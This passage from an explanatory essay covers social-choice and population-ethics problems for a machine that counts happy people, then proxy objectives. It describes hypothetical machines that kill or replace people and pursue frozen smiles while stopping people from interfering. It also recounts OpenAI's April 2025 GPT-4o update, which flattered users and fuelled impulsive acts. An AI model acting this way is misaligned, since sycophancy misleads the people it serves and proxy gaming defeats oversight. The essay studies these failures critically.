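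The single ranking may violate completeness, continuity and independence. For example, it might rank gambles by their worst possible result. The machine would then compare plans by the level of the worst-off person in the worst case, without adding anything up. But a shared ranking determines when Ann's situation is better than Ben's, so this approach assumes the comparison between people that Nisan questioned.

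Brandl and Brandt avoid that assumption by using only people's rankings of outcomes. To compare two gambles, they imagine drawing one outcome from each, and assume a person prefers the gamble more likely to give her the better outcome. She scores a pair of outcomes 1 if she prefers the first, −1 if she prefers the second, and 0 if she is indifferent. The machine averages the scores over the possible draws, adds the averages across people, and prefers the first gamble if the total is positive. Brandl and Brandt call this rule pairwise utilitarianism.

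In one sense these utilities are canonical, because a person's ranking fixes each score and leaves no unit to choose. But each score compares two outcomes, so it doesn't measure how good either one is on its own. Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only rule in their framework that treats people alike and satisfies Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, provided there are at least five basic outcomes and people can hold a rich enough variety of preferences.

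The rule can resolve the earlier cycle, in which the library beat the park by four votes, the pool beat the library by four, and the park beat the pool by two. The best plan is a lottery that gives the park and the pool a 40 per cent chance each and the library 20 per cent. This lottery ties with each of the three options, and no other lottery beats it.

Brandl and Brandt get round Arrow's theorem by giving up transitivity. Suppose Carol likes a holiday by the sea best, then one in the city, then one by a lake, and likes staying home least. She can have the lake for certain, a 40 per cent chance of the sea and otherwise home, or a 60 per cent chance of the city and otherwise home. The lake beats the gamble on the sea 60 per cent of the time. The gamble on the sea beats the gamble on the city 40 per cent of the time and loses 36 per cent of the time, and they tie otherwise. The gamble on the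 city beats the lake 60 per cent of the time. If Carol prefers whichever option more often gives her the better holiday, her preferences form a cycle.

Someone could try to exploit Carol as they did the machine that paid three times for the same park. Brandl and Brandt reply that if she could choose from all mixtures of the options at once, she could pick the best one and would have no reason to trade it away. This is a good reply for a machine that is given a full list of its options in advance, but it is less reassuring if the options arrive one at a time.

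The rule also ignores how much better one result is than another. It matches people's preference for 4.9 for certain over a 40 per cent chance of 5 and otherwise 0, because 4.9 is the better result 60 per cent of the time. But if the chance of 5 rises to 60 per cent, the rule counts everyone as preferring the gamble, even though it risks a fall to 0 for a gain of 0.1.

Brandl and Brandt also consider what happens if both people and the machine must maximise expected utility. With at least four outcomes, equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are then compatible only if each person sorts outcomes into just two classes, those she approves of (utility 1) and those she doesn't (utility 0). The only rule that works for such preferences ranks gambles by the expected number of people who approve of the outcome, where each person decides which outcomes she approves of.

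### When the line itself is uncertain

So far the designer has known where the line is. Suppose instead that the line, L, is uncertain, and let F(w) be the probability that L is at or below w. Statisticians call F a cumulative distribution function. A person at level w counts as happy if the line is no higher than w, so her probability of being happy is F(w). For people at levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ,

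expected count = F(w₁) + F(w₂) + … + F(wₙ).

The machine now adds up a number, F, for each person, which depends on her level. F never falls as the level rises and always lies between 0 and 1. F is a bounded cardinal utility, even though the machine was only supposed to count happy people.

If the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, F(w) is w/10 and the expected count is a tenth of total satisfaction. For a fixed population, the machine then makes the same choices as it would under Dolores's original proposal to maximise the average. The earlier example with two futures for five people shows how much the machine's choices depend on beliefs about where the line is.

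| Where the line might be | Expected count if people are at 10, 10, 10, 3, 3 | Expected count if people are at 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Anywhere from 5 to 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Anywhere from 6 to 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Uncertainty about where the line falls can also remove the conflict over the unwanted gamble. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each person at 4.9 adds 0.49 to the expected count. A 40 per cent chance of 5 adds only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the machine chooses the safe plan, as everyone wants. It will rank gambles the same way as anyone whose utility matches F except in the choice of zero and unit, but it can still override people who feel differently about risk.

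Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that the reasoning also works in reverse. If a person's utility is continuous, never falls as outcomes improve, and has a minimum and a maximum, we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives it the form of a cumulative distribution function. The expected utility of a gamble then equals the probability that its result will match or beat an independent random benchmark with that distribution. So we can describe the same choices as maximising expected utility or as maximising the chance of reaching an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, in which people supply their own probabilities, and also suggest using targets in group decisions.

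Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the benchmark might be a threshold the person wants to reach but cannot locate exactly, although they find none of their interpretations completely convincing. In their account, someone who thinks low benchmarks are more likely than high ones is averse to risk, because her utility rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

A machine that assigns more probability to low lines will similarly favour people who are badly off. Suppose F(w) is the square root of w/10. Having Ann at 9 and Ben at 1 then gives an expected count of about 1.26, while having both at 5 gives about 1.41. If every line from 0 to 10 were equally likely, both outcomes would give 1.

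The probabilities also supply the unit that preferences lacked. The difference between F(8) and F(6) is the probability that the line lies above 6 and no higher than 8. If we stretch the scale of happiness and move the possible lines with it, that probability stays the same. So the designer only needs to compare people's levels and say how likely each possible line is. But a given level must still mean the same thing for everyone.

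There may be no true line to be uncertain about. "Happy" may be like "bald", which Greaves uses as an example of a vague word. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, though nobody can know it. If "happy" has a hidden boundary like this, F can describe the designer's ignorance of where it is. Others think that usage leaves a range of acceptable boundaries and that no fact makes any one of them correct. On that view, F would describe how much importance the designer chooses to give each boundary.

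On that second view, the designer could say that one outcome definitely has more happy people only if it has more under every acceptable line. In the table, the future with people at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6 passes this test if the acceptable lines run from 5 to 7. If they run from 0 to 10, neither future passes, so the machine needs F to choose.

The formula also requires the line to be independent of the machine's choices. If a richer future raises people's standards, as Bhutan's designers feared, the machine cannot use the same F for every plan. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that preferences can break the rules of expected utility when the benchmark depends on the gamble.

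The designer must also want to maximise the expected count rather than the expected square root of the count. Suppose a machine can either put all 1,000 people at 7, or put 600 at 10 and 400 at 0, and the line above which people count as happy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Under the first plan, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,000 are happy and a 30 per cent chance that none are, so the expected count is 700, compared with 600 under the second. But the expected square root is about 22.1 under the first plan and 24.5 under the second. A machine that maximises the expected square root would therefore choose the second plan, which guarantees that 600 people count as happy but leaves 400 at the bottom of the scale.

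If people have different standards, each person can have her own uncertain line, and the expected count is the sum of a different F for each person. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's result lets us set each person's F equal to her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expected count then equals the sum that range normalisation produces, so the machine would still give the ice cream to B in Nisan's example.

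## A counting machine that can create or remove people

In the examples so far, the same people existed whichever plan the machine chose. A machine that chooses between whole futures would also affect who is born and who dies. "The number of happy people" could then mean at least three things, which are equivalent only while the population stays fixed.

### Number, share or present people

Suppose the line is at 7 and ten people are alive, six at 8 and four at 3.

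| | Happy people | Share happy | Happy among the ten now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 | 60% | 6 |
| Remove the four unhappy people | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Add a million people at 0 | 6 | Under 0.001% | 6 |
| Add twenty people, half at 9 and half at 3 | 16 | 53% | 6 |
| Add twenty people at 9, at the cost of one present person's happiness | 25 | 83% | 5 |

A machine that maximises the number of happy people doesn't count miserable people, so it would add a million of them if that helped make one more person happy. It would also choose eleven people at exactly 7 over ten people at 10.

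A machine that maximises the share of happy people has a reason to get rid of the four unhappy people. It would rate a world containing only one person, who is happy, above a world of eight billion in which one person is unhappy. Dolores's partial answer was to have each person's present model score a future in which that person dies. If Dan wants to live, his low score stays in the average after his death, so killing him doesn't improve it. Dolores accepted that the machine would then treat a suicide the person wants as a gain. But a man in passing despair might also give his own death a high score.

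The designer could instead count everyone who ever lives, according to how well their whole life goes. Killing an unhappy person would not remove her from that count, although the machine could still raise the share by preventing the births of people likely to be unhappy. Whether a new generation raised the share would also depend on the distant past. If 30 per cent of all past people had happy lives, a new generation in which 40 per cent do would raise it. If historians discovered that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than previously thought, so that the true figure was 50 per cent, the same generation would lower it. *Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages* credits this kind of objection, originally aimed at maximising average well-being, to the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1981.

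The third objective counts only people who are alive now. It fits the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes this slogan and points out that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A machine with this objective would use up any resource that only later generations will need if that made one more living person happy.

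A more moderate view counts present people and the children who will actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) attributes this view to the classical utilitarians. It works well for a government whose policies hardly affect who is born. It is less useful to a machine deciding whether to create Eve, because she is an actual child under one plan and a hypothetical one under the other. If the machine counts her happiness in favour of creating her, it is again maximising the number of happy people.

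Some philosophers hold that a person's future misery is a reason not to create her, but her future happiness is no reason to create her. A machine that followed this view would not add the million people at 0, but it would need a line between lives worth living and lives that are not, as well as the line for happiness.

### A rule with two conditions

Dolores saw that adding new people's satisfaction to the total would be disastrous, because the machine could score best by killing everyone and building "resource-cheap barely-sapient happy monsters" that always report maximum happiness. Nisan had raised the related problem that present people have a reason to copy themselves if new people get an equal say. Dolores's remedy was to require every action to maximise both the utility of all foreseeable minds and the utility of all minds now alive.

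Applied to counts, the rule can leave the machine with nothing it may do. Suppose ten people are alive and there are three options.

| | Happy people now alive | New happy people | All happy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan B | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Plan A is best for the people now alive and plan B is best for everyone counted together. No option is best by both measures, so the rule forbids all three, including doing nothing. Conflicts like this would be common, because new people need food, space and energy that present people could use.

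Dolores might have meant the second condition as a veto. On a strict reading, the machine first finds the plans that are best for present people and uses the total only to choose between those. It then picks A, even if B would create a million happy people. On a weaker reading, a plan is acceptable if it leaves at least as many present people happy as doing nothing would. Both plans pass that test, and the machine picks B. But B could pass by making Ann unhappy and two of her neighbours happy, so this veto doesn't protect any particular person.

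The group with the veto also changes over time. Under the strict reading, the machine would make one more person happy today even if that made a thousand people born next year miserable. Next year those thousand would belong to the protected group, and the machine would give up a great deal to undo what it had done.

Dolores said that the rule excludes happy monsters to the extent that they use resources present people will eventually need. The machine can still build them from the remaining resources, and counting leaves more of these because the machine gains nothing by raising present people above the line. Dolores also expected the rule to eliminate "repugnant conclusion scenarios". The strict veto does prevent the machine from sacrificing present people to create a larger population, but it has no effect on a choice between two future populations when everyone now alive does equally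 well either way.

### The repugnant conclusion and its counterpart for counts

A machine that maximised total well-being would run into the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in the 1970s and 1980s. However happy a population is, some larger population of lives barely worth living has a higher total. On a scale of well-being, zero is the level of a neutral life, one that is as good for the person living it as a life with no experiences. Ten billion people at 9 have a total of 90 billion, while a trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion. The machine would therefore choose the second population.

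Under a headcount, the counterpart of Parfit's conclusion is that any group of people far above the line is worse than a group with one more person and everybody exactly at the line. This is easier to accept in one way, because if the designer has set the line high, everyone in the larger group is happy, whereas Parfit's trillion people have almost nothing to live for. But the total requires a large gain in numbers to make up for a loss in quality. If ten people are at 10, it takes fifteen people at 7 to give a higher total, but only eleven to give a higher count.

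The count also ignores any misery that comes with the extra person. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill, discusses the "Very Repugnant Conclusion", according to which a population in bliss is worse than one with vast numbers of people in agony and enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising total wellbeing leads to this conclusion, but the barely good lives must be numerous enough to outweigh the agony. Under a headcount, eleven people just happy enough to be counted and a million in agony are already better than ten in bliss.

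Maximising the share of happy people avoids both conclusions but leads to another. Suppose 90 people out of 100 are happy. Adding 20 people at 6.9, just below the line, lowers the share to 75 per cent, while adding one person who is tortured all her life lowers it only to 89 per cent. Given that choice, the machine would add the tortured person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called a preference of this kind the sadistic conclusion, and maximising average well-being leads to it too.

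### A level for having enough and a level for adding people

Some economists deal with new people by setting a critical level. *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) defines this as the level of well-being at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If the machine maximises total well-being, the critical level is zero. If it maximises the number of happy people, every level below the line is critical, since adding someone there doesn't change the count. If it considers only present people, every level is critical. If it maximises the share of happy people, there is usually no critical level, because each new person either raises or lowers the share.

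A designer could subtract a positive critical level from each person's well-being before summing. If the critical level is 2, someone at 0.1 contributes −1.9, so a trillion such people no longer outweigh ten billion at 9. But a hundred people at 1 contribute −100, while one person at −10 contributes −12. The machine would add the one person whose life is terrible rather than the hundred whose lives are worth living. With this method, any critical level above zero leads to the sadistic conclusion, and any at or below zero leads to the repugnant conclusion.

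Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, avoid the dilemma by using both a threshold for having enough and a critical level for adding people. Their rule first adds up the shortfalls of people below the threshold, giving extra weight to the worst off, and ranks outcomes with smaller totals higher. If the totals are equal, it subtracts the critical level from the well-being of each remaining person, adds up the results, and ranks outcomes with larger sums higher.

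Here is a simplified example without the extra weights, in which the threshold is 5 and the critical level is 7.

| Levels of well-being | People with enough | Total shortfall below 5 | Sum of (level − 7) for those with enough | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Third |
| 5, 6, 6, 8 | 4 | 0 | −3 | Second |
| 5, 9, 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 | First |

A headcount with the line at 5 would rank the second population first because four people in it have enough. The new rule ranks three people who are mostly better off above that population.

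The critical level cannot be lower than the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 5 and the critical level 3. Adding someone at 3 to a world containing one person at 3 would make no difference, so adding someone at 4 instead would be an improvement. People below the threshold have absolute priority, so any population whose members below 5 are at 3 and 4 would rank above any population whose only such member is at 3. The rule would therefore rank people at 3, 4 and 6 above people at 3, 9 and 9, although two people are worse off in the first group and nobody is better off.

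Frankfurt's headcount is a limiting case. The designer can add a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, and as the penalty grows, the size of the shortfalls matters less. In the limit, the rule first minimises the number of people who do not have enough. For a fixed population, this also maximises the number who do. If the population can change, minimising the number who do not have enough is a fourth objective, and an empty world satisfies it as well as a world where everyone is happy.

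Bossert and colleagues prove that their rule avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions only when the threshold is at the neutral level and the critical level is above it. People whose lives are not worth living then fall below the threshold, so the machine never ranks adding them above adding people with good lives. The critical level, being above neutral, stops a large number of lives barely worth living from outweighing a smaller, happier population.

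This solution is elegant, but "enough" now means only that a life is worth living. Setting the threshold at a level most people would call happy brings back the sadistic conclusion, because many decent lives below it can have a larger total shortfall than one terrible life. Absolute priority is also very demanding, since no number of blissful new lives could justify moving one person from just above neutral to just below it.

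### What the numbers have to mean

The choice of zero did not affect which total was higher when the population was fixed, but it can when the number of people varies. Two people at 5 have a total of 10, and three people at 4, 4 and 1 have a total of 9. If we add 3 to each person's number, the totals become 16 and 18, so the larger population now has the higher total.

Economists express the problem as one of information invariance, which requires a ranking to stay the same when we change the numbers without changing the information they carry (Blackorby and Bossert 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). If the zero is arbitrary, a ranking that depends on it fails this test. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, show that rules for changing populations need more information than rules for fixed ones to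 avoid impossibility results. They suggest supplying it through norms that restrict which utility numbers are allowed. For example, a designer might require every neutral life to get 0 and every life of some standard good quality to get 1. Someone would then have to decide which of Ann's possible lives is as good as which of Ben's.

The headcount and the share do not need this extra information, because they still use only a yes or no for each person.

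Replacing well-being with income does not avoid the difficulty. In their 1997 note, Blackorby and colleagues considered rules that rank populations by people's incomes and give the same ranking whatever prices are. Suppose that under such a rule it is acceptable to add Eve with an income of £10,000. If all prices and incomes fell to a tenth, everyone would be as well off as before, so adding Eve with £1,000 should be acceptable too. Since the ranking does not depend on prices, adding her with £1,000 must also be acceptable when prices have not fallen. Repeating this step makes it acceptable to add Eve with an income too low for her life to be worth living. The only alternative is a rule under which adding anyone is unacceptable, however happy they would be.

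### Eckersley's case for machines that stay unsure

Philosophers have proved impossibility theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy several plausible conditions together. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued from these theorems that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a fully definite objective function.

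Arrhenius proved one of the theorems, a stricter version of one of Parfit's paradoxes. Suppose the best lives score around 100 and a life that scores 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| W | 100 people at 100 |
| X | 10,100 people at 3 |
| Y | 10,100 people at 2 |
| Z | 100 people at 101 and 10,000 people at 1 |

The first condition is that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Let W be such a happy population and X a population with lives barely worth living, so W is at least as good as X. The second is that if two populations are the same size, the one where everyone is equal and better off is better, so X is better than a worse-off population Y of the same size. The third is that equality can make up for a loss to a few very well-off people if enough badly off people gain,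 so Y is at least as good as a less equal population Z. The last is that an outcome doesn't become worse when everyone in it gains and people with lives worth living are added. If Z is W with these changes, Z is at least as good as W. Together, the four conditions imply that W is better than itself.

With the line at 50, a headcount avoids the contradiction by violating two conditions. It treats X and Y as equally good because nobody is happy in either, and it ranks Z above Y because Z has 100 happy people. The share of people who are happy also violates the last condition, because the 10,000 new people in Z lower it from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent.

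Eckersley considered several ways to keep a definite objective. One is to combine total and average well-being, but an exchange rate that seems sensible for today's population might give the average almost no influence in a far larger one. Another is to learn the objective from human feedback. If the system learns a complete ranking, the theorems still apply to it, and the supervisors' choices between pairs of outcomes will contain the same conflict. Learning from living people may also favour them over everyone born later. A designer could instead accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

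He preferred to let the machine remain uncertain, and proved how much uncertainty the theorems require. If the machine may treat two outcomes as incomparable, it must do so for at least two steps of the cycle. One is not enough, because the other three steps would together imply the wrong ranking for it. The machine could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

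A machine that can't compare two options still needs a way to proceed. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a better option, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is a choice that can violate the conditions, and asking a human relies on judgements that may form the same cycle. Assigning probabilities does not help if the machine simply uses them to take an average. A machine unsure where the line was still had a definite expected count for each outcome. A machine that averaged the scores of rival theories would likewise have a complete ranking, and the theorem would apply to that ranking too.

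Philosophers also disagree about the premises. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, agrees that some values cannot be placed on a single scale, but argues that two populations do not become incomparable just because they differ in size. If he is right, the designers need a better reason to make the machine withhold judgement. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, criticises several well-known impossibility theorems, yet sees vagueness about value as a promising way to escape or soften them, which partly supports Eckersley. Knutsson (2024) denies that population ethics is especially difficult and thinks that largely correct answers have already been published. If so, and if the designers could recognise those answers, there would be no case for building in uncertainty.

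*Against population ethics* rejects any ranking of worlds by how many people they contain and how happy they are. A person can reasonably refuse to rank them, but a machine whose plans would create different populations will still choose one of those plans. It could choose by following rules about permissions and promises instead of a ranking.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful machines with definite, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither claim. Uncertainty seems to me a doubtful safeguard, because money, energy and control are useful for most objectives, so a machine might seek them even if it is unsure which objective is right.

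### Replacing people with happier ones

Maximising either the number or the share of happy people allows the machine to replace people. If it kills the four unhappy people in the first example and creates four new people at 8, the number rises from six to ten and the share rises to 100 per cent. Happy people can be replaced too. If Fay is at 9 and the resources that support her could support two new people at 7, replacing her raises the number of happy people by one.

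Judging whole lives makes replacement less attractive, because an early death usually makes a life worse. But it doesn't protect someone whose life has already gone well enough. Suppose Fay has had enough good years that her life as a whole would count as happy even if she died at fifty. Killing her then to make room for somebody else would not lower the machine's count. A strict veto for present people protects her better, provided that each person holds her own veto. Otherwise the machine could make up for killing Fay by making another living person happy.

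Replacement would be much easier with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom use this term for machine minds that might have experiences and desires. A human baby takes nine months to produce and years to raise, but a computer could delete one digital mind and immediately run a copy of a newer, fully developed one. Economic pressure might make this routine. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived a long time, these minds would have a strong claim to more life. A machine that counted only how many happy minds were running at a given moment would ignore that claim, because replacing one happy mind with another doesn't change the count.

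### Digital minds that are cheap to make happy

Shulman and Bostrom take the happy monsters seriously as possible beings whose interests matter. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might need far less energy than people and think thousands of times faster. Designers could free them from the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, or give them desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist.

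*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply to the paper, objects that it conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. One digital mind might gain more than any human could, or a great many might each gain a modest amount. Only the second affects a headcount, so this machine would not sacrifice everyone to a single utility monster, but it would be very responsive to large numbers of minds that need few resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so the machine will choose the digital minds if all these minds are happy.

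The machine would also choose the design that needs the fewest resources to count as happy, and copy it. Forethought calls this the monoculture problem and argues that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one with the same number of identical lives. Most theories cannot support that conclusion, because they consider only how well off people are. The draft proposes counting near-duplicates for less as they accumulate. In a crude version, the first mind of a given kind might be worth 1 and each copy half as much as the one before, so even a trillion copies would together be worth less than 2, and less than three very different minds.

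The remedy requires a measure of how similar two minds are, and the draft's author admits choosing parts of the structure to get desirable results. A critic writing on the Cosmos Institute's blog objects to encoding preferences in a formula and presenting the output as derived rather than chosen. The draft also treats suffering the same way as happiness by default, so the trillionth copy of a mind in agony would add almost nothing to the badness of the world. Its author concedes that the view has hard-to-accept implications for very bad worlds.

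Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would get about 99.99 per cent of what they could have had. Humans might get over 90 per cent of the value they would get from having everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. A machine that maximises the number of happy people would not choose this compromise, since giving the last 0.01 per cent to digital minds would produce a few more happy ones. The designer would have to reserve the human share as a separate constraint.

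Limits on creating minds could also help. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside money for each child. People who copied themselves might have to share their vote with their copies, which would answer Nisan's worry about giving new people an equal say. Similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory if we would accept them for humans with the same abilities.

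It is harder to keep such an arrangement in place once digital minds outnumber us. Designers could create minds that want to uphold it, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure her consent. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' property rights, even if the children grew up content.

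## Machines trained on signs of happiness: smiles and thumbs-up ratings

A machine that counts happy people needs a test for who is happy, whether it counts humans or digital minds. Bhutan's officials use a long questionnaire, and Dolores wanted to ask simulated people. A designer could instead train a machine to look for signs that people already give, such as smiles, or to collect quick ratings, such as a thumbs-up. Smiles and ratings are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for happiness. A proxy works as long as increasing it also increases happiness, but a machine that pursues the proxy may find ways to increase it without increasing happiness.

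### Hibbard's loving machines

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that written laws could control a superintelligent machine, because it might search them for loopholes like a clever lawyer. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed giving machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values, with people's happiness as a reward and their unhappiness as a punishment. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict how happy people will be later and value that predicted happiness, because a machine rewarded only for immediate happiness would give a child sweets instead of a vaccination.

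Hibbard warned that a machine maximising a single number, such as average human happiness, might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to resemble a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, but he gave no formula for weighing one person against another.

A designer who only wants a headcount could use the recogniser to classify each person as happy or not happy, then count the happy ones. But if Ann smiles at everything and Ben rarely smiles even when he is delighted, a recogniser that applies the same standard to both faces will often fail to count Ben when he is happy.

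### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft chapter from 2006, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful machine with these values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. These pictures would be far easier to make than happy people, so the machine would make them instead if its recogniser accepted them.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) called this an unfairly poor implementation of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would certainly not mistake molecular pictures for people.

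Yudkowsky answered in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that telling a picture from a person is easy, but examples may not teach a machine that the difference matters. If none of the labelled photographs shows a molecular picture of a smile, a concept of "smile" that includes such pictures fits the labels just as well as one that excludes them.

More than one concept can fit the same labelled images. A black-and-white image with two pixels can look four different ways. A concept sorts images into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. If we label three of the four images, two concepts still match every label, and they differ on the fourth image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can look 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different ways, so even millions of labels leave an astronomical number of concepts. Which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern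 it tends to pick up first.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he admitted might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of forest with tanks and 50 without. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' photographs with tanks all came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

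People reject the tiny smiling faces as real smiles because they know what the machine is for. But someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

Yudkowsky added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would go wrong. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it could fix a face into a permanent smile and manufacture copies. This is a stronger objection than the one about tiny pictures, because better smile recognition doesn't help when the faces really are smiling.

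Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004. One process would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Another would learn how to act, rewarded for the happiness that the first process recognised. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The revision would let people correct the machine's mistakes while they still had more power than it did. But the machine would also be learning which beings count as people, and if it got that wrong, agreement from things that aren't people could reinforce what it learned.

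### Knowing what people mean and aiming at it

Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Deep learning has made this criticism look weaker than it did in 2008. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by training a network on games against itself. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that AlphaZero also searches through possible moves. It could also use the rules of chess to check who had won each game, and there are no such rules for checking whether someone is happy.

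Language models have since learned to apply vague human concepts, including happiness, to unfamiliar cases. Most would classify a galaxy of tiny smiling pictures as containing no happy people. Some critics conclude that machines can learn far more of what we value from examples than Yudkowsky expected. Others reply that a superintelligence was always going to understand what people meant, and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue what they meant.

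Knowing what people want doesn't make a machine pursue it. A car salesman paid on commission may know that a customer needs a smaller car and still sell him the larger one. Similarly, a machine rewarded for smiles could predict that people would hate having their faces frozen in a smile, and use that prediction only to stop them from interfering.

Hibbard's plan, however, was to train the recogniser first and then make it the machine's objective. A better recogniser would improve the machine's objective as well as its knowledge, so modern learning does help his case. How much it helps depends on whether the recogniser stays accurate in the cases that a powerful machine seeks out. Suppose it wrongly accepts one unhappy scene in a million, which would be excellent for sorting photographs. A machine looking for the easiest scene to produce that the recogniser accepts would find about a thousand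 mistakes among a billion unhappy scenes. It would choose one of them if that were easier than making somebody happy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also included more recent data and changes to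 memory.

Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not claim they were the only cause.

The company did not give the signals' weights, but invented numbers show how changing them can alter a model's behaviour.

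| | Primary signal | User approval | Score if approval has 20% of the weight | Score if approval has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than a third of the weight, although neither answer has changed. Like Ann's and Ben's utilities, the two signals have no natural common unit, so the designer has to choose how to weight them.

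OpenAI reported that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

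Several checks had failed to stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to trust their reaction over the testers' doubts. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it was a poor check on a model that training had already pushed towards winning approval.

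OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It also planned to let users choose between default personalities.

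These promises would change how OpenAI uses people's reactions, but it did not promise to stop training on them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere write that human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants. Developers now often combine it with synthetic data based on written principles.

### How training enlarges a small preference

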